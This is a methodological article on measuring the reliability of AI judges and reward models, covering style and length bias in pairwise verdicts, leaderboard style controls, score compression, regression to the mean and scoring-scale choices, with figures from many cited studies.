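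The rewrite also has to preserve the quality gap. A summary of a flawed answer may leave out the sentence that contained the flaw, leaving the evaluator nothing to find. It also helps to paraphrase some solutions without changing their style, because if the verdicts change, the rewriting itself is affecting them.

### Crossing quality with style

A crossed design keeps differences in style but balances them across comparisons. The experimenter writes each solution in several styles and shows every combination, so the better solution is the more elaborate one as often as it is the plainer one. Two styles give four comparisons per pair of solutions, and three give nine. If every gap range contains all the combinations, style doesn't vary with the gap.

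*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind for reward models, which are AI models that score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. The answer with the higher score counts as the model's choice. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause to the end of the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

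The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in conversation, mathematics, programming and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the better and the worse answer, which keeps differences between models out of the comparison. For the conversation prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers. For mathematics and programming, they sampled answers repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong. They then prepared three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type).

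The nine comparisons per prompt fall into three groups. In "easy" comparisons, the better answer has the more elaborate style. In "normal" ones, both answers have the same style, and in "hard" ones, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. These are the results for three of the reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
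| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the worse answer was more elaborate in style. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and apparently tends to pick plain answers. A benchmark in which better answers were always more elaborate would have ranked SOLAR far too low.

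Log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), put the Skywork figures on a common scale. On the normal comparisons, the difference in quality alone gives the model log-odds of 1.1 of choosing the better answer. A style advantage for that answer adds 1.0, and a style disadvantage subtracts 1.2. On average, then, style affected the model's choices about as much as quality did.

The style difference varies greatly by subject. In conversation, the detailed plain version of a good answer averages 351 tokens (pieces of words), against 40 for the concise version. In programming, the figures are 628 and 503. Yet the Skywork model's accuracy on hard comparisons was only 30.7% in programming and 28.4% in mathematics. A plausible reason is that it could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones in those subjects, so even a modest style difference decided the verdict.

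"Easy" and "hard" refer to style here, not to the size of the quality gap, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure. Their results therefore show how style changes accuracy, but not whether the effect fades as the gap grows. The practical value of the scores is also uncertain, because their correlation with the performance of models trained on the rewards was 0.55, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). These reward models are now old, but researchers still use the design. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports reward-model results with the same three groups.

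### Adding length to the curve

When the experimenter can't redesign the pairs, regression can estimate the effect of length from verdicts on natural ones. The method adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry curve. For the mixed evaluator, whose numbers are invented, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.10 × Δ + 0.35 × *L*))

where *L* is the number of doublings in length from the worse solution to the better one. *L* is 1 if the better solution is twice as long, 0 if the lengths are equal, and −1 if it is half as long. Differences in headings, lists or presentation order can enter as further terms.

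Each point of quality adds 0.10 to the log-odds of a correct choice, and each doubling of length adds 0.35, so a doubling of length offsets 3.5 points of quality (0.35 / 0.10).

| Length of the better solution | Log-odds at a gap of 3 | Accuracy at a gap of 3 | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 | 66% | 7.5 points |
| Equal | 0.30 | 57% | 11.0 points |
| Half as long | 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 | 49% | 14.5 points |

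At a gap of 3 points, a worse plan that is twice as long is slightly more likely to win. The equal-length curve shows how the evaluator responds to quality when a difference in length can't affect its choice.

The effect of length in percentage points shrinks as the quality gap grows, even though the length coefficient stays the same. At a gap of zero, the longer of two plans wins 59% of the time and the shorter 41%, a difference of 17 points before rounding. At a gap of 20, accuracy is 91% if the better plan is longer and 84% if it is shorter. Someone looking only at percentages might conclude that length stops affecting the evaluator's choices on easy pairs. Testing this requires adding a Δ × *L* term to the regression, which lets the length coefficient change with the gap.

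Regression can't separate the effects of quality and length if the two always vary together. If quality and length differences have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation. A crossed design avoids this by making the correlation zero. The exchange rate between length and quality needs its own confidence interval, computed by resampling whole problems, because its denominator is the quality coefficient and it becomes very unstable when that coefficient is close to zero.

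### Style controls on leaderboards

This kind of regression became well known through AI leaderboards. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the result was easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

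Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the models' general strength, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length term to zero to predict which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This narrowed the range for the same model to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena's voters may favour long answers too, so a closer match with their votes doesn't directly show that the method measures quality better.

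They also tried averaging the results for longer and shorter answers, much like the split-curve diagnostic, but this was easier to cheat than the regression. Cutting most of a model's bad answers down to a few characters raised its win rate by 40.8 points, because the few long answers left were the good ones and counted for half of the average. The regression, with a penalty on large length coefficients, limited the gain to 8.5 points.

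Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction in August 2024, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds four variables to the site's Bradley-Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. The length difference is divided by the answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Length was the dominant factor. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

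The site, now called Arena, has since extended this method. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for emoji counts and tone, after which Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose on the leaderboard. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases, including a preference for the answer on the left. But in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the uncorrected model by default on its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. An estimate of how much extra length offsets a given difference in quality is similarly unlikely to carry over from one task to another.

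### When length carries real quality

The main objection to all these controls is that length may be part of what makes a solution good. A plan that explains which streets to avoid during school hours is longer and more useful than one that doesn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. If evaluators rightly prefer such answers, correcting for length removes some of the real difference in quality.

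Separating quality from length is a serious problem for leaderboards, which have no independent measure of how good each answer is. Suppose an evaluator responds only to quality, with a coefficient of 0.10 per point, and each doubling of length comes with 2 extra points of quality on average. A regression without a quality term would give length a coefficient of roughly 0.20 per doubling. Setting that coefficient to zero to correct for length would penalise models for their better answers.

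If the regression included a measured quality gap, the length coefficient for the same evaluator would be zero, because the quality term would already account for the 2 points. But this only works if the objective covers everything that matters. If drivers also value clear instructions, the length coefficient may reflect that reasonable preference instead of a bias.

The quality measurements also have to be precise. Suppose that true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, that the standard error of the measured gap is 7.07, as in the earlier simulator example, and that the true gap has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of length doublings, which has a standard deviation of 1. For an evaluator with no length preference, the regression would give coefficients of about 0.06 per point of quality and 0.2 per doubling. These imply an apparent exchange rate of 3.3 points per doubling, almost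 the same as the mixed evaluator's. The length coefficient is positive because length helps to predict the part of true quality that the simulator missed.

An experiment can show whether length itself affects verdicts, which regression can't settle. The experimenter can add words that contribute nothing to a plan, or cut repetition from it, and see whether verdicts change while the measured quality stays the same. If the goal is instead to measure how well the evaluator chooses between plans as planners actually write them, length is a legitimate clue and the uncorrected curve is the one to use. That curve stays valid only while length and quality are related as they were in the test.

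### When the weaker model is right

A stronger model's writing can sway a judge even when its answer is wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this with mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. Eight AI models solved problems from three collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics, and then served as judges. Each judge saw two solutions in both orders, without the correct answer, and had to say whether both were right, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was.

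When exactly one solution was right, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest judge, did so in 23% to 28%. Random guessing among the four possible verdicts would be correct 25% of the time.

Stephan and colleagues then plotted the judges' accuracy on these pairs against the performance gap between the two models that wrote the solutions. They defined this gap as the overall accuracy of the model that was right on the problem minus that of the model that was wrong. The two were strongly correlated, with a squared correlation above 0.78 for the judges they plotted. Judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% when a much stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

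Every pair has the same quality gap, one right answer against one wrong answer, and only the general ability of the models that wrote the answers changes. The result is therefore not a discrimination curve, though it may resemble one. The judges were following something that correlates with ability. Stephan and colleagues suspect that it is style, because better models write more convincingly.

To support this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from word frequencies or from sequences of parts of speech. These were right about 70% to 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a judge said "both right" in 60% of cases, a classifier that always predicted this verdict would be right 60% of the time. Word frequencies also depend partly on the content, including the kind of problem.

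The choice of problems may explain part of the pattern too. When a strong model fails where a weak one succeeds, the problem may contain a trap that catches strong models in particular. A strong judge could make the same mistake and side with the wrong answer, whatever its style. Rewriting both solutions in a common style would help separate the two explanations.

Stephan and colleagues found that the judges were still good at identifying the better model overall. In every pair of models, the large judges chose the better model's answers more often. Using a judge to pick the better answer to each problem was much less successful. The answers that the two best judges picked were on average only 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than those of the better model alone.

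### Rankings and repeated text

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether pairwise verdicts rank models in the same order as accuracy does. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, removing the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, chose between pairs of answers without seeing the reference answer, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into a ranking.

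On four benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The figure was 20% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the judge itself scored just 4.9%. When Remeli and Hardt added the same four style differences that Chatbot Arena uses, along with a term for judges favouring models from their own family, the rankings barely changed.

That was surprising, because in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't use correctness to choose between them. Even so, a ranking based only on these pairs resembled the accuracy ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. Some feature of the answers other than correctness evidently indicated which model was more accurate.

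One such feature was echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for when a model reaches its final answer but doesn't stop, and goes on to repeat phrases or make up further questions and answers. On the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers contained an echo, with rates from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

An experiment tested whether echo causes the preference by appending the question and answer three more times to one answer in pairs that had no echo. The judge was OpenAI's o3. On 500 pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the echo and rose to 81% when B had it. Nothing else in the answers had changed, so the change can't be due to correctness.

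Lengthening an answer by repeating text made it less popular here. A single length coefficient combines this penalty with any reward for useful or merely impressive detail, and the two can partly cancel. Padding may therefore still affect the evaluator's judgments even when the coefficient is small.

On 108 pairs with one right answer, moving the echo from B to A lowered the share choosing A by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 21-point fall to a 6-point rise. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the effect disappears when the judge can rely on correctness. But the penalty may be just as strong as before and rarely enough to overturn a clear difference. If the judge would otherwise be right on 95% of such pairs, an echo effect of the same size in log-odds as before would produce a fall of about 13 points, which is within the interval.

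### How both findings can hold

The two studies seem to disagree about how much style matters because one examines single verdicts and the other mainly examines rankings. A bias that distorts many verdicts can leave a ranking unchanged, or even make it clearer, as long as it favours the better model.

Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and another independently answers 50% correctly. A biased judge prefers the stronger model's style. A fair judge picks the correct answer in 85% of the pairs where only one answer is correct, and guesses when both are correct or both are wrong.

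| Which answers are right | Share of pairs | Biased judge picks the stronger model | Fair judge picks the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger model's | 35% | 95% | 85% |
| Only the weaker model's | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100% | 75% | 57% |

Both judges rank the models correctly, and the biased one separates them more clearly. But when the weaker model has the right answer, the biased judge picks it only 20% of the time. The fair judge is much better for choosing the best answer to each question.

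Remeli and Hardt corrected for the number of words, headings, bold elements and lists. These counts don't capture convincing reasoning or a confident tone, so the correction could leave most of the bias that Stephan and colleagues suspect. The two studies also used different judges, and some of those used by Stephan and colleagues were much less capable than o3.

The biased judge's ranking depends on the stronger model having the more attractive style. If the weaker model's developers taught it that style and the stronger model lost its advantage, the same bias would cut the stronger model's share of wins from 75% to 28%, reversing the ranking. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons, and their benchmarks all have definite answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* looked at the broader question of whether a model is well aligned and found that AI judges' preferences did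 not correlate with more concrete measures.

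## Whether score differences match quality differences

So far the evaluator has only had to say which of two solutions is better. Many evaluators instead judge each solution alone and give it a number, called a pointwise score. People read the difference between two scores as a measure of how much better one solution is. If three routes score 9, 8 and 6 out of 10, the first seems slightly better than the second and much better than the third.

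This reading assumes that the evaluator can order solutions correctly, give larger score differences to larger quality gaps, and do so equally at every level of quality. An evaluator can order solutions well but lack the other two abilities.

### The slope of score differences

To test whether score differences match quality differences, the experimenter takes pairs with known quality gaps, subtracts the worse solution's score from the better one's, and plots the result against the gap. The slope of the line fitted to this plot is the number of score points the evaluator gives for each unit of quality. A straight line through the origin means that score differences are proportional to quality gaps. If the line rises and then flattens, the evaluator's score differences are about the same for large and very large gaps.

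The right slope for a plot of score difference against quality difference depends on the scale. If the instructions define a route's score as 100 minus its optimality gap, the slope should be 1. On a loosely defined scale from 1 to 10, no particular slope is correct, but the slope should be the same for good and poor solutions. To check this, the experimenter has to repeat the plot in several bands of quality.

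| Route's optimality gap | Even evaluator's score | Compressing evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 47 |
| 40% | 60 | 68 |
| 30% | 70 | 86 |
| 20% | 80 | 95 |
| 10% | 90 | 97 |
| 0% | 100 | 98 |

The compressing evaluator's scores show a ceiling effect, a form of score compression. Improving the worst route by 10 quality points raises its score by 21 (a slope of 2.1), while the same improvement to the second-best route raises its score by only 1 (a slope of 0.1). This difference isn't visible in the overall results. Both evaluators order all 15 pairs correctly, and one line through all the pairs has a slope of about 1 for each evaluator. For routes 20 quality points apart, the compressing evaluator's scores also differ by 20 points on average.

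Compression doesn't affect the order as long as the scores are exact, but they rarely are. If each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two scores varies with a standard deviation of 4.2. The even evaluator would still order the two best routes correctly 99% of the time, but the compressing evaluator would do so only 59% of the time. In general,

comparison noise = √2 × τ / *b*

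where τ is the standard deviation of a single score and *b* is the slope at that level of quality. For the compressing evaluator, the comparison noise is 2 points among the worst routes and 42 among the best. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't help, because τ and *b* would both grow tenfold.

A constant offset cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, but this alone doesn't show that either judge gets the differences between essays wrong. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation can't reveal an offset or a wrong slope (differences that are consistently too large or too small), because it stays the same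 when every score is shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant.

### Comparing gap sizes with a human's

Without an independent measure of quality, the experimenter can at least compare an AI judge's score differences with a person's. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the study described earlier, did this for 20 pairs. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program) and a version cleaned up by an AI. The paper reports these average gaps on a scale from 1 to 5.

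| Criterion | Human's gap | AI judge's gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 |
| Structural clarity | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Naming clarity | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 |
| Comment usefulness | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 |

The human and the judge ranked the code similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness. They also gave the cleaned-up versions similar usefulness scores, 4.25 from the human and 4.75 from the judge. They disagreed mostly about the raw output, which the human rated 3.00 and the judge 1.30. The ratio of the judge's gap to the human's varies from 1.1 to 2.8, so no single conversion factor would turn the judge's gaps into the human's.

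The human rater was a volunteer with no experience in reverse engineering. When the volunteer rated four pairs a second time, only 25% of the ratings stayed the same, and the average change was 0.94 points. Individual ratings were therefore very noisy, but the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference.

### The range ratio and its labels

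Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a different comparison. Item response theory comes from educational testing and infers a hidden quality from observed ratings. In their version, the probability that a solution receives a score of at least *k* is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the solution's hidden quality, βₖ is the quality at which a score of *k* or more becomes more likely than not, and α is how sharply the probability changes around that point. Choi and colleagues estimate θ from the judge's scores and again from the human scores. For each, they calculate a range:

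range = median θ of solutions with the highest score − median θ of solutions with the lowest score

The range ratio is the judge's range divided by the humans' range. If the humans' range is 4 and the judge's is 2, the ratio is 0.5. The judge then goes from its lowest to its highest score over a range of quality half as wide as the humans', so a given improvement moves its score about twice as far. Choi and colleagues call judges with ratios below 1 "hypersensitive" and those with ratios above 1 "insensitive", and both labels fit the formula. But they describe the effects the wrong way round, saying that hypersensitive judges fail to distinguish solutions that humans would rate differently and that insensitive judges amplify differences.

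The confusion matters because 136 of the 140 ratios they report, for seven judges and 20 criteria, are above 1. They conclude that AI judges perceive quality differences more broadly than humans. But according to the formula, the judges needed a larger quality difference than humans did to cross the scale, so their scores were compressed relative to the humans'.

Even this reading is uncertain, because the formula uses the lowest and highest scores that a judge gave. A judge that never went below 3 out of 5 could still have a ratio near 1. The estimates of θ also have roughly the same spread for every rater, so the ratio depends heavily on how often each rater uses its extreme scores. A rater that gives its top and bottom scores to 5% of solutions each has a range of about 3.9, while one that gives them to 40% each has a range of about 1.7, even if both put the solutions in the same order.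 A slope against independently measured quality doesn't have this problem.

On the study's image tasks, the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the humans' scores. A ratio of ranges means little there because the judges and the humans didn't agree on which images were better.

### From a score difference to human agreement

If one system scores 2 points higher than another, someone who has only the scores needs to know how likely people are to agree that it is better. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for machine translation, where researchers compare systems using automatic metrics. BLEU, the traditional metric, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. CometKiwi is a neural network that estimates quality without a reference.

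Kocmi and colleagues had human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. They sorted the pairs by the difference in metric score. For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often the metric and the humans preferred the same system. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and read these thresholds from the curve.

| Agreement with humans | BLEU difference needed | CometKiwi difference needed |
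|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 0.42 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 0.67 |
| 90% | Never reached | 0.85 |

The lowest part of the fitted curve is unreliable. Agreement should be 50% when the scores are equal, but the formula starts at half of its upper limit. For BLEU, which levels off below 90%, it therefore predicts less than 45% agreement at that point.

These percentages also depend on which systems people compare, since a pool with many near-ties gives lower agreement at the same score difference. Kocmi and colleagues found that a BLEU difference of 2 points meant about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when the systems were unrelated. They lacked the data to test whether the thresholds hold equally across the scale, for example whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as a rise from 60 to 61.

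The same method works for any pointwise evaluator. For the delivery routes, the experimenter would group pairs by score difference and count how often the higher-scoring route is shorter.

A score difference can be statistically significant but too small for people to notice reliably. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good and differed in score only because of the choice of test sentences. Suppose one system leads by 0.10 CometKiwi points, and the lead varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 3. With 500 test sentences, *p* is about 0.46. With 10,000 sentences and the same lead, *p* is below 0.001. According to the fitted curve, people would agree with a lead of 0.10 only about 56% of the time in either case. Kocmi and colleagues found this pattern in real translations, where larger test sets lowered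 the *p*-value but hardly changed the score difference. They still recommend significance tests, especially for small differences, because a lead that is only sampling noise isn't evidence of a difference in quality.

### Evidence of compression

AI judges often give high scores to nearly everything. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The judges scored one response at a time. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69%. These models are now old, but newer judges' scores can also reach the top of the scale.

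In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated chat dialogues portraying violence against women, for research on detecting abuse. Four AI judges and a group of human annotators rated how faithfully the dialogues portrayed the crimes, from 1 to 5. The judges gave an average of 5.00 to dialogues that GPT-5.2 wrote from a direct prompt and 4.99 to those from the paper's own method. The human averages were 3.80 and 4.75, respectively. With four judges and 50 scenarios, an average of 5.00 means that only about one rating at most was below 5, so the judges' scores could not show that any other dialogues were better.

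The human ratings cover only 10 scenarios per system. A ceiling may also be only part of the explanation. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured GPT-5.2's dialogues because the dialogues were compact and closely restated the scenario, leaving fewer inconsistencies to find. They had earlier checked the judges' agreement with humans and found coefficients of at least 0.925 out of 1, but they used only dialogues from their own method, which humans rated 4.62 on average. Two raters who both give mostly 4s and 5s will agree closely whether or not they can tell good dialogues from poor ones.

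In the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found what looks like compression at both ends. Compared with the human scores, the judges averaged 62 points higher on the weakest fifth of the essays, 216 points lower on the strongest fifth, and about 88 points lower overall. After adjusting for this overall harshness, the judges still scored the weakest fifth 150 points too high and the strongest fifth 128 points too low.

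Sunkavalli registered the audit's main hypotheses before collecting data, but this comparison was an exploratory addition. It also has a statistical problem, because the human scores used to sort the essays into fifths contain errors of their own.

### Regression to the mean

Some essays are in the top fifth because they are excellent, and others because a human rater was generous that day. An evaluator that makes no errors will give the second group lower scores than the rater did. It will also give higher scores to essays that are in the bottom fifth because a rater was harsh. This regression to the mean looks just like compression.

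Suppose the true quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 100 points and the human scores add an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top fifth by human score then averages 198 points above the mean, but only 99 of those points reflect quality, and the other 99 are error in the essays' favor. On average, a perfect evaluator would score these essays 99 points lower than the humans did and the bottom fifth 99 points higher.

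A rough calculation suggests that unreliability in the human scores explains about half of the pattern in the Brazilian essays. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the top fifth should average about 252 points above the mean. After the adjustment for harshness, the judges' scores for the two extreme fifths were off by an average of 139 points. In a separate collection of English essays, scores from pairs of trained raters had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. If the Brazilian human scores have a similar reliability, say 0.7, a perfect evaluator would be off by 0.3 × 252, or 76 points. The judges' slope would then be about 0.64, so their scores would still be compressed, but less than the raw figures suggest. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, and the actual reliability of these human scores is unknown.

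A better test uses two independent human ratings of each essay. The experimenter sorts the essays by the ratings from rater 1 and then compares the evaluator with rater 2, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. In the invented example, rater 2 would give the top fifth an average of 99 points above the mean. A perfect evaluator would do the same, so the illusion disappears. An evaluator with a slope of 0.6 would average only 59 above the mean, and the remaining difference of 40 points would be real compression. The slope itself is

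*b* = Cov(evaluator, rater 1) / Cov(rater 2, rater 1)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two sets of scores rise and fall together. This works if the errors of the raters and the evaluator are independent of one another and rater 2's own scores aren't compressed.

Sunkavalli ran the two-rater test on four sets of English essays, with 11 judges. In two sets, all 11 judges scored lower relative to rater 2 as quality rose. The median slope was −0.72 in one of these sets, where the scale had a range of 5 points, and −3.28 in the other, where the range was 12. A third set showed no compression. In the fourth, which contained long narratives, the judges' scores were more spread out than the human's. Compression therefore occurs in some tasks, but an experimenter can't assume it.

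The same error affects a plot of score differences against measured gaps. In the earlier simulator example, where the true gaps had a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator with a true slope of 1 would appear to have a slope of 0.67. Measuring the gaps with exact route lengths avoids this error.

### Telling the causes apart

Low slopes and frequent ties can have several causes, which need different remedies. To tell the causes apart, the experimenter can look at the distribution of scores, the slope in each band of quality, and the evaluator's pairwise verdicts on solutions with tied scores.

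| Cause | Where the scores collect | Where the slope is low | Pairwise verdicts on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling effect | At or near the maximum | Among good solutions | Mostly right |
| Avoidance of extremes | In the middle | Among the best and worst solutions | Mostly right |
| Coarse scale | On a few values across the scale | Nowhere, on average | Mostly right for all but the smallest gaps |
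| Real insensitivity | Anywhere | Wherever the evaluator can't see the difference | Near 50% |

A coarse scale can keep the right slope because its rounding errors average out. Suppose an evaluator perceives quality perfectly on a scale from 0 to 100 but has to round to the nearest 20. If two routes are 5 points apart, they will get the same score about three quarters of the time. Otherwise they will fall on either side of a rounding boundary and get scores 20 points apart, so the average difference is still 5 points.

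The pairwise verdicts show whether the evaluator can detect quality differences that don't appear in its scores. If it picks the better of two tied routes 80% of the time, it can often tell them apart, but the scoring format doesn't capture the difference. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, and a different format won't help. The experimenter should control for length and style here too, since an evaluator can also break ties by choosing the longer solution.

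### Finer scales and other number ranges

A scale with more steps is the obvious remedy for ties. Girrbach and colleagues ran all 12 judges on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. The table shows how often the preferred response scored higher, tied or scored lower for three of the judges.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Tied | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5 points | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
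| Llama 3 70B | 10 points | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 5 points | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10 points | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 5 points | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 10 points | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For Llama 3 70B, the finer scale added 11.1 percentage points of correct orderings and 4.3 of wrong ones, so the five-point scale had hidden some of the model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones. For InternLM2.5 20B, the finer scale added 17.4 points of correct orderings and 17.8 of wrong ones, no better than breaking the ties at random. Averaged over all 12 judges, it added 9.4 points of correct orderings and 8.2 of wrong ones. Most of the extra detail was noise, at least when measured against GPT-4's preference labels.

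Very short scales may be a clearer problem. Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for rating dialogue with five-point and seven-point versions. Reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, was between 0.57 and 0.87 on the three-point scale and between 0.90 and 0.95 on the five-point scale. Seven points brought no consistent further gain. The higher reliability shows that the scores were more consistent, but not that they were more accurate.

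Changing the numerical range of a scale can also shift the scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ranges with the same judge, responses and criteria, then converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average score GPT-5-mini gave its own responses was 97.4 when the range was 0 to 5, 93.3 when it was 0 to 100, and 88.3 when it was 0.3 to 0.7.

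Across six benchmarks and the 12 other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale. Awkward maximums had the largest effect. With a range from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% for a range from 6 to 7. Some of the smaller differences are probably random variation between runs, since about 23% of scores moved that much with the range from 0.74 to 1.48 in one experiment and 16% in another.

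Kim and colleagues made these comparisons with the 0–5 scale, not with true quality. A lower average means the scores have moved away from the ceiling, but the 0.3–0.7 range may lower every score without separating good responses from better ones. The comparisons do show that scores from different ranges aren't interchangeable, even after conversion to a common scale. An experimenter choosing a range should compare the slopes among good solutions instead of the average scores.

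### Averaging over possible scores

An AI model assigns a probability to each score it might write, and the single score it outputs discards most of this information. The probability-weighted score keeps it:

score = Σ *k* × P(*k*)

where *k* runs over the possible scores. Suppose a judge gives one route a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another route a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. Its most likely score is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.1 and 4.4.

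Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted scores generally ordered pairs at least as well as ordinary ten-point scores, raising average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Random tie-breaking helped the ordinary scores, since it orders half of the tied pairs correctly by chance. Weighting failed for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because the model didn't follow the new prompt.

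They also asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. This method was competitive with the others at ordering pairs, but its scores correlated much less well with human and GPT-4 ratings because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A judge that gives 0.98 to a good response and 0.99 to an excellent one orders them correctly, but the scores barely reflect the difference in quality.

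Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found more mixed results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For each model, they compared how often the most likely level and the average level, rounded to a whole number, matched human labels. With Jev, the rounded average matched significantly more often on four of seven sets of human ratings and never significantly less often. With Perplexity's Decider, it did better on two sets and worse on two. The two methods also used differently worded questions, so averaging may not explain all of the difference. Rounding also removes the fractions that separate tied solutions, so this comparison is a poor test of whether averaging breaks ties.

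Weighting can't help when a judge puts all its probability on a 5 for every good route. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Running the judge many times and averaging the scores gives a similar number but takes longer. Repetition mainly makes scores more stable, though. Sunkavalli found that it didn't make the essay judges as accurate as a second trained human on most of the English essay sets.

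### Recalibrating the scores

If the scores rank solutions correctly but the spacing between scores is wrong, the experimenter can convert the scores using solutions of known quality. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 human-scored essays. Subtracting each judge's average offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. A linear conversion, which also stretches or shrinks the scores, reduced it to 154, but this further improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible conversion that matched the whole distribution of human scores did worse (178 points) because 100 essays were too few to fit it.

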